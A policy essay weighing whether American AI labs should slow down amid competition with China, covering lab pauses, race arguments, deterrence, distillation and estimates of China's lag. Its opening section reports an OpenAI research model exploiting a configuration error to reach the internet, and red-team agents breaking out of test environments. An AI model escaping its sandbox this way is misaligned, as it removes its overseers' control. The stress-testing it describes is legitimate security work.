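| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause |
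| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No return date announced | Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pre-training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | No matching delay announced |

OpenAI said in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" while it made its research systems more secure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

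OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. It has described the cost of the pause only in general terms. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

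Altman also decided against taking OpenAI public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wanted to see how investors received Anthropic first, but both explanations may be true.

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence that it is willing to slow down for the common good. Its own agents had just broken into other people's systems or slipped out of its control, and a lab without competitors would also stop to fix that. But the pauses do show that competition doesn't determine a lab's schedule down to the week, and Sacks was right about that.

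Anthropic's delay is a better test, since no incident prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American labs are usually a few months apart at most, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese models. A lab that pauses briefly is therefore more at risk of being overtaken by American rivals than by Chinese developers.

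Delaying also sets a lab back more than it used to. The research group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then.

Anthropic has used the delay to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Some of that work serves Anthropic directly. The company told investors that the delay would help prevent theft of its intellectual property and its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also warned them that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause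 and security failures*, 2026).

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. The prospectus had already disclosed, on 26 October, a delay of more than a month, and funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock on the day of the announcement. An earlier decision gives a better idea of what a lab loses by waiting. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and because other labs kept advancing in that time, its lead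 shrank. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

None of these steps clearly caused a rival to slow down. Anthropic's pause in August comes closest, but Anthropic had its own breaches to deal with. The lack of a clear response doesn't prove that rivals would ignore a longer pause. In Gan's model, two labs slow down only partly even when the third almost stops for good, so an 11-day pause is unlikely to produce a visible response. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to each other's restraint, but only if they can see it, and Anthropic's competitors can't see when it starts training.

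OpenAI has matched Anthropic on one of the easier steps, a promise to give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. According to thezvi, neither lab has fully kept the promise, because both also want to protect their trade secrets.

According to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026), Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI might adjust its pace, possibly together with other labs, and conceded that some might not join. A few days later, he wrote publicly that no American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and that the labs needn't wait for new laws to begin earning trust. He wanted the government's help with international coordination.

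### China as an argument in Washington

The labs have mostly made decisions in response to other companies, yet the industry focuses on China when it addresses the government. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper ad that read "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI plan and brought it up in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Transformer collected these examples and many others.

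Companies have often used the race with China as an argument against particular rules. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race in 2025. Others used the argument to seek public money. Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Two years earlier, Altman had privately wanted to beat Google's lab.

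Companies also draw opposite policies from the premise that states are racing to lead in AI. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that democracies stay ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position serves the company's commercial interests, since Chinese models compete with Anthropic's and Chinese customers would buy from Nvidia.

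These people may still be sincere. Transformer, whose main funder has close links with Anthropic, grants that some of them are "true believers with legitimate concerns". The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, then started an investment fund that bets on chips, energy and data centres. He may have been investing according to his beliefs. One test of sincerity is whether someone accepts a loss to act on what they say. Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, and one of its executives put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is some evidence of sincerity, though the ban also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from Claude.

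The argument about China affects government policy whether or not the labs make it sincerely. A lab's leaders may give little thought to Beijing when they choose a release date, but a government that fears China will be reluctant to slow all its labs at once. Without China as a rival, the labs would probably keep racing each other for customers, but Washington would lose its main reason for letting them.

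## The case for staying ahead of a rival state

The argument for staying ahead of China could be right even though companies have used the race as a sales pitch. Leopold Aschenbrenner made it in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Katzke and Futerman report. In June 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to the South China Morning Post's *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the US the "superhero" and China the "supervillain".

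These officials mostly state the conclusion. Aschenbrenner gives reasons for it, which come down to four premises:

1. Superintelligence gives whoever has it first a decisive advantage.
2. China will pursue it whatever America does.
3. A Chinese victory would be worse than the extra risk that comes from hurrying.
4. America can hold a lead and then spend it on safety.

Amodei reaches a similar conclusion, proposing a coalition of democracies in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Its members would share advanced chips with each other, deny them to adversaries, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression. He wants membership to become so attractive, and staying out so disadvantageous, that ideally the whole world would join. In an earlier essay, quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, he expects even the worst adversaries to eventually "give up competing with democracies"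 to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a superior foe.

Both men think AI is dangerous and see that danger as a reason to lead. Aschenbrenner expects the greatest risk to come from a close race in which neither side dares to stop.

### How decisive the advantage would be

Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's 20-to-30-year advantage. Amodei similarly writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines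 from the Second World War.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even nuclear weapons, which normally protect a weaker state from a stronger one. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

The same arithmetic makes a short lead look much less impressive. In April 2026 Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, according to a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald. Six months at ten times the usual pace is worth about five years of military progress, which is useful but far smaller than the gap in the Gulf War. A lead of a few months would be decisive only if AI systems improved their successors fast enough to go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. Aschenbrenner thinks this is plausible. Katzke and Futerman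 agree that a decisive lead would require such a jump, because rivals could otherwise keep up, or intervene while the advantage was still growing.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics would stop mattering. China is strong in several of these, and Aschenbrenner himself notes that in a decade it built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and conclude that winning is worth less than advocates of racing suppose.

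Anthropic wants America to lead, but its *2028* (2026) describes a continuing contest in which China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more widely. It warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. If so, a country that falls six months behind can recover.

A defender of staying ahead can answer that even a temporary disadvantage may be serious. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it to find flaws in American infrastructure. That is a good reason to want a lead in software security, as in many other technologies. But it would justify a substantial risk of human extinction only if losing the race would be close to permanent.

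### Whether China would go ahead anyway

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese Communist Party had not yet recognised the importance of AGI. He expected it to do so once it saw automated software engineers, booming AI revenue and trillion-dollar data centres. If he is right, American progress would itself bring China into the race. Katzke and Futerman add that if China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, America has no rival to beat. Aschenbrenner would reply that no responsible government can plan on its adversary remaining unaware.

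TheZvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticises Amodei for saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless and then ruling out most of what might stop them. TheZvi supports export controls, but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely. The Chinese response to Amodei's September essay gives this some support. The essay called for a slowdown and for keeping advanced chips away from China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to curb China's development and exclude it from AI governance. The proposal offered Beijing little, though Beijing might have rejected any American proposal.

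Defenders of the race also argue that an AI treaty would be unstable even if both governments took the danger seriously. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built some more gained very little. An agreement to keep none would be much less stable, because the first country to cheat could threaten everyone else. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty on superintelligence would have the same weakness. If a few months' lead is decisive, either side could win with a secret crash programme, and each would fear that the other had started one. An autocracy, with no free press or independent courts, would also find such a programme easier to hide.

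Katzke and Futerman answer that a state won't want to cheat if superintelligence is likely to destroy or overthrow whoever builds it. The race would then be an assurance game, and verification wouldn't need to be close to perfect. They also expect the necessary data centres to be too large to hide, but concede that this could change if developers learned to train superintelligence in scattered or much smaller ones.

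Their answer works only if both governments agree with them about the danger, because a government that thinks the risk is small would still be tempted to cheat.

### How bad a Chinese victory would be

Past dictatorships have all ended eventually. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would remove what ended them, because robot soldiers don't mutiny and an AI could examine every citizen for signs of disloyalty. Anthropic likewise argues that authoritarian rule has always been limited by its need for people to carry out surveillance. Both cite China's treatment of the Uyghurs as a warning. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Chinese government's intentions and that it might behave responsibly abroad.

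*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei is alarmed by a Chinese lead because China is autocratic and runs a high-tech surveillance state. But that describes how the Chinese government treats its own people, who will live under it whoever builds superintelligence first. If China comes second, it will presumably have the same tools of repression a year or two later. Once America had clearly won, Aschenbrenner would have it promise not to interfere in China's affairs if China accepted limits on dangerous technology. Amodei's coalition might go further and use its advantage to obtain democratic reforms. Without such reforms, the case for beating China rests mainly on what a victorious China would do to other countries. Aschenbrenner points to its designs on Taiwan and its wish for a China-centred world order. These are evidence of ambition, but they fall well short of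 showing that China would conquer the world.

An American victory might not preserve democracy either. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat China's armed forces could also defeat any opponent at home, and that a handful of people would control it. In a race, those people would have built it quickly and in secret, with little public oversight. Amodei accepts much of this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he also wants democracies to avoid uses of AI that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

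Amodei's safeguards include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and an off switch, controlled by judges or a legal panel, for those the country uses elsewhere. Most of this needs legislation, and Amodei opens the same essay by complaining that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. Haste therefore weakens the protections that make an American victory preferable. Such a victory would probably still be preferable, and Katzke and Futerman themselves would rather see a world dominated by the United States than by China or Russia, provided that America stayed liberal and democratic.

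The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, goes further in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an attack on the coalition strategy. He thinks nobody is close to knowing how to control a superintelligence, so a coalition that built one first would lose control of it. He wants both countries to develop AI tools that people can control, but not to build superintelligence. Defenders of the strategy reply that a year or two of extra safety work could make control possible, which is why they want a lead. Aschenbrenner was fairly confident of this in 2024, but Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, judges that later research on deceptive behaviour in AI has weakened his case for optimism.

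### Two numbers

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might race even though it takes the danger seriously. Suppose America is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of it, which would lead to extinction. If America holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds one instead. A government that regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction would choose to build, because holding back doubles the chance of the worst outcome from 10% to 20%.

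The answer changes if Chinese domination is bad but not as bad as extinction. Count extinction as a loss of 100. Building costs an expected 10. If a Chinese victory is a loss of 80, holding back costs 20% of 80, or 16, and America should still build. If it is a loss of 30, holding back costs only 6. The break-even point is 50, so hurrying makes sense only if a Chinese victory would be more than half as bad as extinction. Here is the same threshold for other levels of risk:

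| Chance of catastrophe from haste | Haste makes sense if a Chinese victory is more than |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10% as bad as catastrophe |
| 5% | 25% as bad |
| 10% | 50% as bad |
| 20% | equally bad |
| 30% | 1.5 times as bad |

Two people who agree about the Chinese government can still disagree about racing it, because they estimate the risk of catastrophe differently. At the 75% risk that Gan assumes for a full-speed takeoff, a Chinese victory would have to be almost four times as bad as the catastrophe to justify racing. At a 2% risk, racing would be justified even if a Chinese victory would be only moderately bad.

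People differ widely on how bad a rival's victory would be compared with human extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton, who helped to lead the Manhattan Project, considered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. For him, even a Nazi victory was only a small fraction as bad as extinction. Aschenbrenner, who fears a dictatorship that could never be overthrown, would put that fraction much higher. Some people think a permanent global tyranny would be worse than extinction.

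The table also depends on the assumption that holding back adds 20 percentage points to China's chance of winning. If China would probably hold back too, or fail, the figure might be 5 points. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, haste would then make sense only if a Chinese victory were more than twice as bad as extinction. If China would almost certainly go ahead and succeed, the figure might be 80 points, and haste would make sense if a Chinese victory were more than an eighth as bad as extinction.

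### What the rival would do in the meantime

The example assumes that China waits while America finishes, but Katzke and Futerman think it might attack. If superintelligence can disable nuclear deterrents, China and Russia would regard an American project as a threat to their survival. They might strike data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. Adding a 5% chance of a war about as bad as extinction to the calculation above raises the total risk of haste from 10% to 15%. A Chinese victory would then have to be 75% as bad as extinction, up from 50%, for haste to make sense.

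Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. America might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project of this size. Or China might believe that it could still win, which requires the race to be so close that America has no time for safety. This is a problem for the stay-ahead argument, because a lead long enough to give America time to be careful also gives China more reason to attack.

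In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack can create stability between rival states. They expect states to watch each other's AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that looks like a bid for dominance. This could range from covert interference with training to, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Wang took this position less than two months after paying for the "America Must Win the AI War" advertisement. If the three are right, America can compete with China in chips and ordinary AI, but China won't let it win outright.

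Deterrence of this kind works only if each government can tell how far along the other is. An intelligence agency that overestimates a rival's progress may recommend an attack on a harmless project, and one that underestimates it may notice the danger too late. Sabotage becomes harder if a developer spreads its work over many sites or keeps copies of its models. Aschenbrenner agrees that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous" at first, but still thinks it is safest to be far enough ahead to stabilise the situation.

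The best precedent for staying ahead of a rival state is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union didn't attack it. However, the Soviet Union had no good way to reach American laboratories then, whereas China now has cyberweapons and long-range missiles. The American monopoly also didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

### Holding a lead and spending it

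Aschenbrenner argues that with a two-year lead, America could pause for six months in the middle of the most dangerous stage of AI development, or move a large part of its computing power to safety research. He calls this cashing in part of the lead. With a lead of only two months, America would rush through that stage without stopping.

The length of the lead matters because it affects how much a delay would help China. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a six-month delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7%. If America is two years ahead, the delay might add only two percentage points to China's chance of winning. The delay is then worthwhile unless a Chinese victory would be more than 1.5 times as bad as extinction. If America is two months ahead, the same delay might add 15 points, and is worthwhile only if a Chinese victory would be less than a fifth as bad as extinction.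 This reasoning is the strongest part of the case for staying ahead, and it gives even someone who fears catastrophe more than a Chinese victory a reason to want a longer lead.

It is less clear that America can get a long lead. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the government tightens export controls and stops distillation. It cites an analysis in which China's Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Bessent estimated the current lead at three to six months, and Amodei estimated in November that it was rarely more than six to 12. So far, having far more chips has not produced a lead as long as either Anthropic or Aschenbrenner wants.

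The United States also loses part of its lead when China copies its work. In 2024 Aschenbrenner described security at American labs as so poor that China could easily steal their most important methods, or a finished model. Anthropic has since begun to train its most sensitive models on isolated computers, UA.News reports. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, doesn't require a break-in. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people linked to Alibaba had tried to copy Claude's abilities through 151 million exchanges with it, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). To the extent that China can copy American models, faster American development speeds up Chinese development too.

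Keeping a lead depends partly on politics. Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that looser export controls and commercial deals differ from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. A government that fully believed in a decisive military advantage from AI would be unlikely to loosen export controls.

Defenders also want a lead to use in negotiations. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that Bessent said in May he didn't think there would be AI talks with China if China were ahead, and that America would set its own best practices and then "roll those out to the world". Aschenbrenner's model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which America offered other countries peaceful technology if they gave up the bomb. But Washington negotiated the Non-Proliferation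 Treaty of 1968 with Moscow, which had thousands of warheads by then, and the treaty mainly restricted countries that had none. In 1946, when America had a monopoly on the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused. The precedent suggests that two strong rivals can agree to restrain everyone else, but it gives less reason to think that a leader can dictate terms to its main competitor.

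Even a long lead over a rival state makes nobody safer unless the leading country uses it to slow down. A lab that stopped alone would fall behind its American competitors first, so the government would have to slow all the American labs together. This version of the argument for staying ahead therefore depends on a domestic rule that applies to all of them.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model help build later ones, with an exception for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, Freedom Bunker reports. If each 90-day wait delayed the next model by 90 days, two generations of models would use up six months, which is all of Bessent's higher estimate. The actual loss should be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research.

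Milder rules would slow America much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would set America back perhaps 1% or 2% in the race, compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power. On those numbers, competition with China is a poor reason to reject safety testing, though it may still be a reason to reject a long pause that binds only American labs. Trump wants to keep the lead but has refused to slow the industry, which leaves each lab free to use its share of the lead to go faster.

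## Whether China is racing, and what it would do if America slowed

The case for staying ahead assumes that China will develop AI at full speed whatever America does. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counts. But the Chinese government may not want what the Chinese labs want, and the labs may not be able to keep up their pace without American models to learn from.

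### What the Chinese government wants

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the dangers of describing AI development as a race, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race for dominance between America and China began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

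Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that they saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close and thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate. The country's leaders had not made AGI a national target. They wanted companies to adopt AI widely, so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. When Chinese labs produced strong models in 2024, the government responded with the AI+ Initiative, which promotes adoption.

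Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chips, accept models one or two years behind America's in the meantime, and try to win by putting AI into robots, factories and weapons sooner. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives examples of this deployment, such as robotaxis expanding across cities and several firms hurrying to mass-produce humanoid robots. Fast follow would be a strange strategy for a government that expected superintelligence within those ten years.

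Beijing has also slowed its own labs before. In 2023, Chinese companies held back new models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Companies still have to run tests and submit them. China was well behind America in 2023, so the delay is good evidence that the government doesn't put speed above everything else. But most of the testing concerns political content, so the delay shows that Beijing will hold back AI that threatens its control of information, but not whether it would hold back AI that endangers humanity.

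There is also evidence that China is racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a trillion-yuan investment announced by the Bank of China, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to America for security reasons. A secret programme would also leave few public signs, and the Wire China article predates both Claude Mythos and a July 2026 speech that ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* called Xi Jinping's biggest on AI so far. Even so, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, written in October 2026, concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", though it warns that America could provoke China into a race.

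Chinese reactions to Amodei's call for a slowdown were hostile. Qi (2026) collected several for the Global Times in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the proposal a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. The foreign ministry asked for "open and inclusive" development and did not say whether China would slow down.

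Amodei's proposal came with tighter chip controls on China, so these reactions are weak evidence of what Beijing would do if America slowed down without them. Ma also suspects America of the same thing Washington suspects China of, and in an assurance game such distrust is enough to keep both sides racing.

### What the Chinese labs want

Some Chinese labs do aim at AGI. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that language models and AGI were a good bet, and that without it DeepSeek might be working on self-driving cars today. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027. Tang Jie of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long".

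Chinese labs also have strong commercial reasons to hurry. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. The smaller ones, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, make no profit and have to keep releasing models to raise money, as Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* explains. An American slowdown would not remove that pressure, and it would give these labs a chance to win customers.

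The technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin calls the belief that China wouldn't slow down "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. That seems too confident about Chinese labs. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* also doubts that China will never slow down, but he says the two countries' AI communities have similar structures and goals. If they are that similar, Chinese labs will race each other much as American ones do. They would probably slow down only if their government made them, or if they ran short of money, chips or American work to copy.

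### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates put Chinese models three to ten months behind. The estimates differ partly because researchers use different tests. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. He suspects that Chinese labs tune their models to the published tests, possibly without meaning to. An American government study in May 2026 found a gap similar to the one on private tests.

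Estimates of the American lead also depend on which models researchers can see. The research group Epoch dates models by their public release and finds that Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average. But American labs often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis of an American slowdown therefore adds about two months to the lead, for a total of about nine.

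China's lag behind the US also changes over time. *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* (NDTV) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. By November it seemed to be growing again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that it could reach nine months, because American labs had made their models harder to copy and the US government had restricted China's access to chips.

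Some widely quoted figures compare the performance or popularity of American and Chinese models but don't measure how long China would need to catch up. Qi cites a Stanford report that found only a 2.7% difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models. On another index, reported by Tom's Hardware, the leading American model scored 65 in November and the leading Chinese one scored 47, which is 28% lower. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese in April 2026. Those models were cheap, so their popularity is weak evidence of who is ahead at the frontier.

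Private tests and unreleased models matter most in deciding whether to slow down, because they come closest to showing what each side can build. Both suggest that the usual estimate of a six- or seven-month gap is too low.

### Drafting behind the leader

ChinaTalk uses "drafting", the cycling term for saving effort by riding close behind someone who blocks the wind, to describe everything Chinese labs gain from following American ones. They can distil American models, adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work, and buy training data and practice tasks a few months later for a fraction of the original price. They also read published research and hear ideas through personal contacts, and spies may steal the rest.

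Distillation is the best-documented of these. It is cheaper than reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and learns from its successes. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that when DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot, one of the accused companies, denies that distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture.

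ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind America but would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. Its estimate starts from a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs. Judging by how models have improved with computing power in the past, that should give America a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves roughly the lag that Epoch observes. ChinaTalk thinks the other kinds of drafting help China a little more.

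The numbers are consistent with each other, but they could still be wrong. China would also be closer than 13 months if extra computing power gave a shorter lead than IFP assumes, or if Chinese labs used their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek has invented methods for doing this. ChinaTalk replies that American labs can run more experiments and have made many more innovations, which seems reasonable, but ChinaTalk doesn't quantify it. IFP's figure for distillation also relies on little evidence, mainly from experiments with DeepSeek's R1.

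A better test may be under way, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect anyone harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation shortens the Chinese lag by 6.5 months and these defences hold, the lag should grow towards a year. They may not hold, because resellers in China sell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and because a model's actions stay visible when it edits files or runs tests on a customer's computer. Chinese labs can learn from those actions without seeing the reasoning, and they seem to have copied most in agentic coding.

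New limits on chips will make the result harder to interpret. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation should have an early effect, mainly on the smaller updates between major models, while limits on rented computing power should affect the large training runs for flagship models. So if the smaller updates get worse first, distillation was probably important.

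### If America slowed down

Dario Amodei argues for a limit on pacing. In a sentence Qian quotes, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that he isn't asking for a halt to training. The lead might therefore last for some time, though how long depends on which lead he means.

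Suppose that China improves its models at the pace America has kept up recently, and America slows down. If China can carry on at that pace from where it is now, it has 6.5 months of progress to make up. If it has to reach the frontier without drafting, it has 13.5. China would draw level after this long:

| America's new pace | China has 6.5 months to make up | China has 13.5 months to make up |
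|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the old pace | 26 months | 54 months |
| Half | 13 months | 27 months |
| Complete stop | 6.5 months | 13.5 months |

In every row, America gives up exactly as much progress as its initial lead, so Amodei's rule holds. But if ChinaTalk is right about drafting, America can give up about twice as much as the usual figure implies.

Which column applies depends on whether a copied model is as good a starting point for new research as an original one. If it is, a Chinese lab can catch up by copying and then continue at its own speed, as in the first column. If copying only makes up for a shortage of computing power, the lab will stall near the frontier because it won't have enough for the next step, which is closer to the second column. *America First* similarly says that labs dependent on the frontier may race to keep up without being able to take over when the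 frontier stops moving.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to believe something like this. He banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to Chinese press reports that AI Under Heaven cites, one reason was that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance catch up and would make it hard to overtake. The Information reported another reason, which was to avoid trouble with the White House. Soviet engineers who copied American chips one for one never caught up. But Chinese labs also do original research, and a copied model that could do AI research would help them take the next step. The outcome in the second column becomes less likely as AI does more of that research.

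The figures in both columns also depend on China's pace staying the same. At that pace, China would take 27 months to catch up with a half-speed America from 13.5 months behind. If Beijing used the American slowdown to raise China's pace by a quarter, catching up would take 18 months. If chip shortages cut China's pace by a quarter, it would take 54 months. Beijing's decisions and its chip supply may therefore matter more than the exact size of the lag.

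### Two ways of slowing down

The first of two policies ChinaTalk examines would limit what American labs can use, such as computing power or the AI systems that automate their research. ChinaTalk expects America to lose part of its lead under this policy but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the one before.

On IFP's numbers, a 16-fold computing advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. Halving American labs' computing power would therefore reduce the American lead without drafting from 13 months to about ten, and cutting it by three quarters would reduce the lead to 6.5. If drafting still let China close half the gap, the actual lead would be about five months with the smaller cut and three with the larger. Astral Codex Ten values a tenfold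 advantage at one to two years, so on its figures each halving would shorten the lead by four to seven months, though the lead would start out longer.

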